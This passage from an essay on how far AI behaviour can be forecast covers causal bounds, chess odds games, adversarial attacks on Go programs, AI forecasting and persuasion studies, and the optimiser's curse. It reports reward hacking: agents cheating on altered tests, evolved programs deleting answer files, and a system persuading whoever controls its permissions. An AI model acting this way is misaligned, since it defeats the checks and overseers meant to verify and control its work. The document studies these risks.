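Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Patients have one of two levels of blood pressure, labelled 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see a patient's type. The AI will now treat people who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows who recovers in the original conditions, and who would recover with the second drug according to two possible world models.

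| Patient type | Usual level | Original conditions: treatment 0 / 1 | Second drug, model A: treatment 0 / 1 | Second drug, model B: treatment 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

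Both models fit the original record perfectly, and with either one the AI would choose treatment 1 in the original conditions. When the second drug arrives, an AI with model A keeps choosing treatment 1, but one with model B switches to treatment 0. The models agree about types 1 and 4, who were already at level 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. They disagree about the other three types because the AI has never treated those patients at level 1.

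The forecaster can still put limits on the AI's preference. Among the 40 per cent of patients who were already at level 1, treatment 1 cures everyone and treatment 0 cures half, which contributes 20 percentage points to treatment 1's lead across all patients. The other 60 per cent could raise or lower this lead by up to 60 points. So the AI may believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better than treatment 0. The record narrows the range, which would otherwise run from 100 points worse to 100 points better, but the forecaster can't rule out either treatment.

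### When the forecaster can rule something out

The paper's first theorem generalises this reasoning to changes that, like the second drug, fix some feature of the environment at a known value. The forecaster can rule out a decision if some alternative would beat it even when every unobserved case goes as badly as possible for the alternative and as well as possible for the decision. If no alternative passes this test, there are always two world models, like A and B, that fit the record but differ on the decision.

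The forecast therefore depends heavily on how common the new conditions were in the record. Suppose that 90 per cent of the original patients were at level 1, that 70 per cent of all patients were at level 1 and would recover with treatment 1, and that 40 per cent were at level 1 and would recover with treatment 0. Among patients taking the second drug, treatment 1 would cure at least 70 per cent. Treatment 0 would cure at most 50 per cent, made up of the same 40 per cent and all of the 10 per cent who had not been observed at level 1. The forecaster could then rule out treatment 0, and because there are only two treatments, the AI would be strongly predictable.

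She can also narrow the range by observing the AI in more environments. If it had already treated patients who took the second drug, and had learned how both treatments affected them, she could infer its preference from those results.

Vaguer changes make the AI much harder for the forecaster to predict. Suppose the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different at the next hospital. Bellot and colleagues proved that she then can't rule out any decision, whatever is in the record. It helps if she and the AI know how common each level of blood pressure is among the new patients. In one example, the new patients are older and 90 per cent of them are at level 1, compared with 40 per cent before, but nobody knows why. For patients at that level, the paper's lower limit on treatment 1's advantage is −55 points, and the limit for treatment 0 is −100. These limits are cautious,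 and the AI might be more predictable than they suggest.

### Weaker assumptions

Bellot and colleagues also relaxed some of their assumptions about the AI. The table gives the lowest advantage, in percentage points, that the AI might believe each treatment has over the other when everyone takes the second drug. A forecaster could rule out one treatment only if the figure for the other were above zero.

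| What the forecaster assumes | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded, and its target is the recorded score | −40 | −80 |
| The AI's beliefs about the original environment are slightly wrong | −55 | −88 |
| The AI has its own measure of health, which agrees with at least 90% of recorded recoveries | −64 | −82 |
| The AI's measure of health could be anything | −100 | −100 |

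In the second row, the AI's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, and the limits are estimated by random sampling. The analysis also covers an AI that doesn't notice small differences between decisions. If it ignores differences of five points or less, the forecaster can rule out a decision only when an alternative beats it by more than five points in the worst case.

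The last row makes the need for a known target precise. If a forecaster has no idea how the recorded score relates to what the AI is steering towards, she learns nothing from the record about the AI's choices in the new conditions, however long it is. The third row is more encouraging, since she doesn't need to know the target exactly, and a close match in the original conditions still narrows the range.

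Unlike these relaxations, extra knowledge about causes tightens the limits. In the medical example, suppose that a recorded feature of the patients accounts for any hidden link between blood pressure and recovery. Among patients who share that feature, those already at level 1 would then be a fair guide to how the others would respond at that level. Bellot and colleagues showed that the limits are tighter under this assumption. They hope their results will encourage researchers to design AIs with known world models, or to find ways of inferring the models that AIs already have.

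Behaviour can be an even poorer guide to an AI's reasons. Bellot and colleagues proved that every possible record of an AI's behaviour is compatible with the AI believing that a patient would have done exactly as well if they had belonged to another group, such as another sex. The same record is also compatible with the AI believing that the difference would have been large. A regulator therefore couldn't tell just by watching an AI whether it meant to treat people fairly in this sense.

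### How far the bounds reach

The bounds don't depend on the AI being more capable than the forecaster. Even a forecaster of unlimited intelligence couldn't tell model A from model B using only the medical record. The bounds therefore don't support Vinge's argument, which depends on a gap in ability. They do show a risk in relying on a good record, as forecasters who extend trends do. An AI's success rate may rise smoothly for years in familiar conditions, and the forecaster still might not be able to say which decision it will make when conditions change. The bounds don't weaken hard limits on the AI's options. If a hospital removes treatment 0 from those options, the AI can't choose it, whatever its world model.

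The theorems cover every world model that fits the record, however far-fetched. A doctor might find model B hard to believe, because it implies that treatment 0 fails for patients of types 2 and 5 at their usual blood pressure but works once a second drug changes that pressure. She could reasonably put most of her probability on model A and expect the AI to choose treatment 1. She would be relying on her medical knowledge and on the assumption that the AI's model is medically sensible, neither of which comes from the record. This raises the dispute about imprecise probabilities again. People who reject definite weights will keep the full range from −40 to +80 and suspend judgement, while those who favour a single number will say the doctor has good grounds for one.

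The theorems also assume that the forecaster knows every decision the AI could make and has seen the results of each. This is reasonable when the AI chooses between two treatments. But an AI that could design its own treatments might choose one that isn't in the record, and the forecaster would then have no data on that treatment's effects, even in the original conditions.

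## How much a gain in ability changes the result

An agent that can design its own options is more worrying if extra ability lets it do much more with them. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable system to get what it wants even from a weak starting position. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extra ability soon stops helping in most real tasks, because people already perform close to the limit. Chess offers a partial test of these views, because a stronger player can start with a measured disadvantage. Experts have long had opinions about how large a disadvantage the best engines could overcome.

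### An amateur with extra pieces

A much stronger chess player can make a game closer by removing some of their own pieces before the start, which is called giving odds. titotal, who is rated about 1,100, tried this against Stockfish 14, whose estimated rating is 3,549. Players conventionally value a queen at nine points, a rook at five, a bishop or knight at three and a pawn at one, so each side normally starts with 39 points.

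| Stockfish plays without | titotal's material lead | titotal's wins | Stockfish's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 14% | about 2% | 1,780 |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% | 1,100 |
| Its queen | 30% | about 90% | 720 |

The last column uses Elo's formula to convert each win rate into the rating of a player who, with a full set of pieces, would have had the same results against titotal. The figures are rough because titotal played only ten games against the engine without its queen, and needed about 50 games to beat it once when it was missing a rook.

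Stockfish did far worse without its two bishops than without a rook, though two bishops are worth only one point more. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so titotal in effect played the opening on equal terms and had usually lost most of the lead before the extra rook could help.

With an extra queen, titotal avoided obvious blunders and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, a lead of 39 points to 30 becomes 27 to 18, so the advantage grows from 30 per cent to 50 per cent. Exchanges also leave the engine with fewer pieces to set traps with.

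Using an advantage also takes some ability. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), perhaps 600 to a good club player and only about 50 to a typical eight-year-old. Children that age lose pieces by mistake so often that starting with an extra one makes little difference.

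titotal drew a lesson about AI from these games. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details were irrelevant because the amateur can't expect to win. titotal answered that by the same reasoning Stockfish should beat an amateur without its queen, and it doesn't. If people discovered a rogue AI early, while it still needed them for electricity and servers, their advantage might be just as decisive.

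titotal acknowledged that the experiment doesn't show what would count as an extra queen outside chess, where secrecy, betrayal and new technology all favour the more intelligent side. A reader added that an AI would not announce itself when it was weakest, so discovering it early is itself a contest of ability. Someone who relies on humanity's head start therefore has to forecast that earlier contest as well.

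### Engines trained to play at odds

titotal's results might look like a measurement of what a superhuman engine can do without a rook or a queen. Engines built for the purpose have since done far better. The volunteers behind Leela, the engine that learned by playing against itself, have made versions for particular odds, and Kaufman runs them on his home computers. He recalled in 2025 that ten years earlier the best engine could give a knight to a typical grandmaster in fast games and come out about level. Some people might have imagined an engine one day giving a rook, he thought, but they would have taken a suggestion of queen odds as a joke.

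Slow games give the human much more time to use an advantage. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a test of this on 29 November 2025. Each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at the speed of a fast game and played up to 12 opponents at once on a single home computer. Players could win prize money for wins and draws. Leela played 31 games without a rook against 17 people, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5.

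The players' ratings averaged 2,166, so Leela performed at 2,321, above the 2,300 that the international federation requires for its FIDE Master title. Twelve of the 17 players were aged 12 to 23 and may have been better than their ratings suggested, in which case Leela's performance was better too. Against the titled players, it performed at 2,417. Leela Chess Zero attributes this to Leela's tendency to allow early draws, which weaker players accepted and stronger ones turned down.

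In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more than they lost over 30 consecutive fast games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports the results. Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, in which most players had three minutes for all their moves, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Grandmasters and international masters then played more than 400 games with the extra time. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best players of fast chess, outscored Leela, by 20 points to 14. Leela performed at about 2,600 on the international federation's rating scale.

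### Why Stockfish was a poor guide

Stockfish looks for the move that works best against the strongest replies. When it has no queen, nearly every line loses against those replies, and its search gives little preference to positions where a person would probably go wrong. The versions of Leela made for odds games learned partly by playing against programs that imitate people. They keep the position complicated until the opponent makes mistakes, often blocking it with pawns so that the opponent's extra material can't get through.

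People do make mistakes. Lichess, the website that hosted the Jerusalem games, gives each player an accuracy score based on Stockfish's evaluation of the moves. Everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97 per cent, and some people lost with scores of 90 to 92. The losers rarely made an obvious blunder. Leela gradually reduced their lead until one serious error made the game close, then won through their smaller errors. The five people who won simplified into endgames they could handle, much as titotal had done.

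The Leela Chess Zero project reports that a person needs to be near international master strength, about 2,400, to break even in fast games against Leela playing without its queen. Stockfish performed at about 720 under the same handicap. Some of this difference comes from the clock and from comparing masters with an amateur, but probably not most of it, since Stockfish was already far stronger than any human at ordinary chess but had no model of its opponent's errors.

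Watching one superior system fail from a bad position gives a forecaster only a lower bound on what superior ability can achieve there. Chess experts had fixed rules, millions of recorded games and years of access to a superhuman engine, and they still greatly underestimated how well engines would play when giving odds. In most other domains, forecasters have much less information.

The effect of time limits supports titotal's view that superior play can't overcome a large enough advantage. In fast games with a rook missing, Leela had a performance rating of 2,909 against some of the world's best players, compared with 2,321 in Jerusalem, where people had about 25 times as long for a forty-move game. The extra time lowered Leela's rating by nearly 600 points, or roughly 130 for each doubling. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games an international master with an extra rook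 can still score evenly against Leela, as can a strong grandmaster with an extra knight. But the advantage needed is much larger than titotal's games suggested, and it grows when people have to hurry.

### What a few strong moves are worth

In an odds game, the stronger player has greater ability for the whole game but accepts a handicap. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, asked what happens when a player has stronger help for only a move or two, as when a cheat consults an engine rarely to avoid detection. He had two copies of Stockfish play each other at a rating of 1,500 and let a full-strength copy choose a few of White's moves. He averaged the scores over a million games for each method.

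The timing of the help mattered a great deal. Letting the helper choose one move at a random point in the game made no visible difference, with White scoring 0.512 a game compared with 0.515 without help. Help at five random points raised the score only to 0.585. In most positions the weaker player's own move is good enough, so the helper has little to add.

Keren then let the helper wait for a position where its move would improve White's prospects by at least a set amount. The table shows the average scores and their equivalents in rating points under Elo's formula.

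| Moves from the helper | White's average score | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | – |
| Up to 1 | 0.656 | 100 |
| Up to 2 | 0.762 | 190 |
| Up to 3 | 0.838 | 275 |
| Up to 4 | 0.907 | 385 |

A better rule compared the gain from stepping in now with the best gain the helper could expect from waiting. It raised the score to 0.705 with one move and 0.822 with two. People are worse than engines at turning an advantage into a win, so Keren suggested subtracting about 0.08 for human players. One well-timed move would then give a score of about 0.63, still equivalent to a gain of about 85 rating points.

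Each extra move raises White's score by less than the one before, at least up to three, which Keren described as diminishing returns. The gains have to shrink as the score approaches one, because it can't go any higher. In rating points, each extra move adds between about 80 and 110, with no sign of a decline. Whether extra ability seems to stop helping can therefore depend on the scale. A fourth move adds little for someone who only wants to win this game, but it helps as much as the first for someone who wants to beat stronger and stronger opponents.

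The experiment also affects how a forecaster should interpret a small gain in average performance. A new system that makes the same choice as the old one 95 per cent of the time may get almost identical results or far better ones, depending on whether the other 5 per cent includes the decisions that matter. Identifying those decisions also takes ability, and in Keren's games the full-strength engine did this by choosing when to step in.

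### A weakness in a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker gets KataGo to build a group that forms a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo seems to misjudge rings, and doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the group. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program playing online.

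No set of ratings can represent these results, because KataGo beats amateurs, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. Elo's formula assumes that one number sums up each player's ability, which works well as long as nobody has looked for a particular opponent's blind spot. Anyone forecasting Pelrine's games from ratings would have been almost certain that he would lose nearly all of them.

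*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness: training KataGo on positions from the attack, alternating many rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these protected KataGo against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three versions, mostly with variations on the ring.

These results weaken any forecast that depends on a system being superior at everything in a domain, including the forecast that people would lose a conflict with a superhuman AI. They give less support to the forecast that people would win. Wang and colleagues found the trick by training against a copy of KataGo that they could play as often as they liked and that did not learn from its losses. Pelrine then copied a method that a computer search had found. People facing a new system in a single contest, with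 no copy to practise on, would have to find its blind spot by luck or by understanding how it works.

A single rating also doesn't capture the ability of Leela's odds versions. They are much better than Stockfish at beating people from a bad position, regardless of how they do against other engines. A forecaster needs to know how good a system is against the opponents and obstacles it will face.

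### AI and human forecasters

Chess involves no chance, so better play can always help until it is perfect. Many real-world events are partly random, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that irreducible error leaves little room to improve on trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting website, are the best test of this claim so far, although their questions also cover business, science and sport. A typical question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026.

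Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professional forecasters into one, and does the same for the ten AI programs that did best on a separate set of questions. It then scores the AI team against the professionals. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
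| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In Metaculus's analysis of the spring tournament, the 95 per cent interval for the AI team's score ran from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions, so either team might have been better. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the AI team often won by more when it won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the professionals' lead in the summer was again too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the top four.

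Programs also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. During the summer contest, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus users gave a program a 15 per cent chance of winning. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that a program won on 5 September and that others came second and fifth. With so few questions, luck plays a large part in the rankings. For example, a program from the company Preseen came third in the spring but had fallen to about fortieth partway through the summer.

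Another comparison comes from ForecastBench, which draws its questions from public data and prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and it warned that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

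Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It argues that a program which follows the market's price will move whenever the market overreacts to news, while a good human forecaster can hold steady. It also had not found AI equal to its own forecasters in work for clients, though it admitted that the sample was small. The objection about prices is fair for market questions, because copying a good price produces a good forecast without any skill. It applies less to the Metaculus tournaments, where Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the programs. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus as showing that professionals always win by a large margin, which doesn't match the results of either 2026 tournament.

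The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he thinks they are now close, although he has been working with Preseen and so has a stake in the question.

All this is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which rules out a meaningful AI lead but not a tie. The AI team's score should stay close to zero if the best people are near the limit, and keep rising if they aren't. Two seasons near zero are too few to tell which is true, and the change from −1.25 to −0.26 could easily be due to chance. Astral Codex Ten expects the answer to become clear within two years.

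The limit may not be so near. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Much of the regular forecasters' error was therefore reducible, though they might not have known it. Nothing shows that the superforecasters' remaining error is irreducible.

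Equally accurate forecasters can also get different results. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times, although the firm's programs missed the top five in the summer cup. His return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and luck may have contributed, but Astral Codex Ten offers a plausible explanation. A person might need hours to find one badly priced question and work out a better forecast, and can bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A program can do the same on hundreds of markets a week. The developer did not expect to repeat his success, because he had already taken most of the easy money and others were now competing for the rest. Irreducible error had little effect on his gains, which depended on speed and were limited by the supply of other people's mistakes.

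AI may also remain weaker at conditional forecasts, the kind planners need most, such as how a party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected AI to improve at them gradually as it became more capable, and thought it was still behind the best people.

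### AI and expert persuaders

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant test, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, exchanged messages with a persuader without being told whether it was a person or an AI, and then rated the statement again. The table gives the average change, compared with people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

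| Persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics by vote, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average.

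The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

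The AI had no measurable advantage in skill once it had to write as little and as slowly as a person. This somewhat supports the idea that experts are near a limit in what they can do with fifty words. Narayanan and Kapoor thought few real tasks would reward speed as chess does, but persuasion by text message seems to be one that does. The rules of the experiment may have exaggerated the difference between the AI and people, since people could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

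A lead in the first hour is also weak evidence of a lasting effect. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. An AI that could talk to the same people repeatedly might do better, but the researchers did not test this.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

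Stakes this small don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction where it matters most to their case for control, for example when a system tries to persuade the person who controls its permissions to make an exception. That person would have much more to lose than a survey participant, and might be trained to refuse. But a system that can write to a thousand such people at once needs only one of them to agree. If each independently had a one in 1,000 chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is about 63 per cent. If the system were persuasive enough to double each person's chance, that figure would rise to about 86 per cent.

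## How often optimisers find solutions outside the forecaster's model

An optimiser that considers a thousand options uses only the one that scores best. A forecaster usually knows what ordinary options are like, but that may do very little to help her predict what the chosen option will be like.

### The best of many options

If the quality of the options is normally distributed, the best of 10 options drawn at random is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, and the best of a million is 4.9 above. These searches amount to roughly 3, 10 and 20 bits of optimisation power.

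Men's heights roughly follow a bell curve. With a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of ten men would be about 186 cm, the tallest of 1,000 about 198 cm, and the tallest of a million about 209 cm. A tailor who has measured a hundred men has probably never met anyone over 195 cm. He could extend the curve to estimate the height of the tallest man in a million, but his measurements would not suggest that many of the tallest men on record had a disorder of the pituitary gland, which produces growth hormone. A forecaster may likewise predict how good the chosen option will be without knowing what makes it so good or what other properties it has.

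### The optimiser's curse

An optimiser ranks options by a score, and scores contain errors. The option with the highest score probably has both a high true value and an error in its favour. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who treats that score as the option's true value should expect to be disappointed, even if the scores are right on average.

In the simplest example in "The Optimizer's Curse", three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks that option and trusts its estimate will overvalue it by 0.85 on average.

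The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. If the true values are one unit apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. If they are three units apart, she picks it 98 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.07. The original paper gave these disappointments as 0.22 and zero, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected because their simulation had contained an error.

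Larger searches make the disappointment worse. Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an independent error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Error then accounts for half the variance in scores, so the best estimate of an option's true value is half its score. The table gives averages, measured from the mean.

| Options searched | Best score | True value of that option | Disappointment |
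|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The share of the winner's apparent gain that is real equals the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. In this example, the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so half the gain is real. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth would be. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior belief about the true values, which in this example means halving every score.

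In this example, a harder search still finds better options. A forecaster who knows how large the errors are can predict both the improvement and the disappointment without knowing which option will be chosen. This fits Yudkowsky's view that results are easier to predict than methods, but her prediction depends on the errors being normally distributed.

### When the winner is nearly all error

Extreme values quickly become very rare under a normal curve, but in a heavy-tailed distribution they become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors can remove almost all the benefit of selection. They assumed that the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail. As an optimiser demands higher and higher scores, the average true value of the options that qualify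 then falls back to the average of all options, because an extremely high score almost always comes from an enormous error, which is no evidence that the option is good.

Suppose that one route in 10,000 triggers a bug in the courier firm's scoring program, which credits it with an enormous, arbitrary saving. A planner that scores 1,000 routes has about a 90 per cent chance of encountering none of these, so it will usually pick a good route. A planner that scores a million routes will encounter about a hundred and pick the one with the largest false saving. On average, that route will be no better than one picked at random. The manager could see only good results from the weaker planner for months, and switching to the stronger one would still make her deliveries slower.

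The proof matters for language models because developers often train them to score highly with a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings. To limit the damage from errors in the ratings, developers penalise the trained model for departing too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty doesn't guarantee safety if the errors are heavy-tailed. For example, if one answer in 100,000 gets a false score of a million, the model's average score rises by ten. The other 99,999 answers can stay the same, so the penalty can be small and an observer probably wouldn't notice the change.

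If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true values, further selection keeps increasing the true value, without limit if the true values are unbounded. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they deliberately searched for text with an extreme score, they found only modest scores. They warned, however, that in practice the errors are probably not independent of the true values, and that future sources of reward might be heavy-tailed.

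Developers can also prevent runaway scores by capping them. But if a genuine solution and a false one can both reach the cap, the score no longer distinguishes them, and the optimiser will tend to settle on whichever is easier to find.

### Surprises from digital evolution

Evolutionary algorithms have many times found solutions that the researchers running them did not expect. Such an algorithm makes random changes to a population of candidate designs, scores each design and copies the best. It has no foresight or understanding of the task, so nobody would call it more intelligent than the people running it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases.

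The researcher Krcah wanted to breed simulated creatures that could jump. At first he scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that scored well without moving. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the body part that started nearest the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

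GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code. It scores each candidate repair by the number of tests the repaired software passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared the output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which every candidate received a perfect score.

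In the third case, Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after being damaged. They described each gait by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and used a simulation to search for the fastest gait for every combination of these fractions. They assumed that no gait was possible if all six feet stayed off the ground. The algorithm found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

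The elbow-walking robot used a new method to reach the result its makers wanted, while the toppling creatures and the empty list satisfied only the measure. A forecaster would probably have failed to list any of these methods, but she could still have predicted some of the results. "The robot will get about" would have been right, and "the creatures will jump" would have been wrong. "The score will be high" would have been right in every case, because the algorithms were optimising the score. The toppling creatures are therefore evidence that people often mistake the result they want for the optimiser's target, rather than evidence against predicting results from targets.

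Some cases fall between the two kinds. Researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper to see how the arm would move a small box without grasping it. Their algorithm found a way to force the gripper open by hitting the box, and the gripper then held the box firmly. The arm moved the box, but the experiment no longer tested how it would do so without grasping.

People may fail to list such methods partly because the designs they think of easily can be hard for a search to find. Watson and Ficici, for example, evolved controls for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook solution steers with slight corrections to left and right, but many of the evolved robots spun in loops or backed into the light. They found that a huge range of settings produced spinning, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance. Spinning also worked at higher speeds, and the spinning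 robots got stuck in corners less often.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a famously surprising move against the Go champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of their second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where strong players would hardly ever have played in that position. Some expert commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at one in 10,000. It won the game and later won the match four games to one.

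A forecaster who knew perfectly how people play Go would have given the move almost no probability, but she could still have predicted correctly that AlphaGo would win. As with elbow walking, only the method was new. In the fourth game, AlphaGo lost after Lee played a move to which it had also given a probability of about one in 10,000. As with KataGo, a weaker player had found a gap in a stronger one's play.

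### How often language models exploit a score

These stories don't show how often an optimiser satisfies only the measure. Since 2025, several groups have counted how often this happens, mostly in AI agents, which are language models that can use tools. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that an agent able to write and run code has many more unintended ways to complete a task. Code therefore makes the domain rich, in the sense used for chess and tournament halls.

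*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses programming problems whose tests have been altered to contradict the written instructions. Models are told to follow the instructions, so they can pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) sets multi-step tasks with shortcuts of the kind that occur in real work, such as a file containing the answers. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to make predictions from data containing a shortcut, which raises their scores on a public test but doesn't work on data they never see.

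The Center for AI Safety's *CheatBench* (2026) offers opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task, from mathematics to office work. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported the benchmark's first results. Other figures come from ordinary tests of ability. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* gives METR's estimate for o3, and its *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers cybersecurity tests by the UK's AISI.

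| Test | Models | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 2025 | o3 | 1–2% |
| Impossible tests, short programs, 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.9% |
| Impossible tests, larger programs, 2025 | GPT-5 | 76% |
| Tasks with several steps, 2026 | 13 models | 0–13.9% |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests, 2026 | 5 models | 7.8–14.1% |
| Data with an optional shortcut, 2026 | 7 models | 20.8–76.1% |
| CheatBench, first results, 2026 | several models | 48.2–81.5% |

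The rates in this table vary too widely to give a forecaster a single base rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such measurements, warns against pooling them because they cover different mechanisms and depend on the task and the set-up. Small changes to the set-up can matter more than the choice of model. On one set of impossible tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. On another, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 per cent to 9 per cent when Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help.

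A measure that reduces cheating in one setting may fail in another. When Prasad and colleagues warned agents not to use shortcuts, the average cheating rate fell by only 6.2 percentage points, and one model cheated more. A single model's rate also varies by task. According to Infobae, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5 per cent of CheatBench's games and in all of the benchmark's knowledge work.

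### What determines the rate

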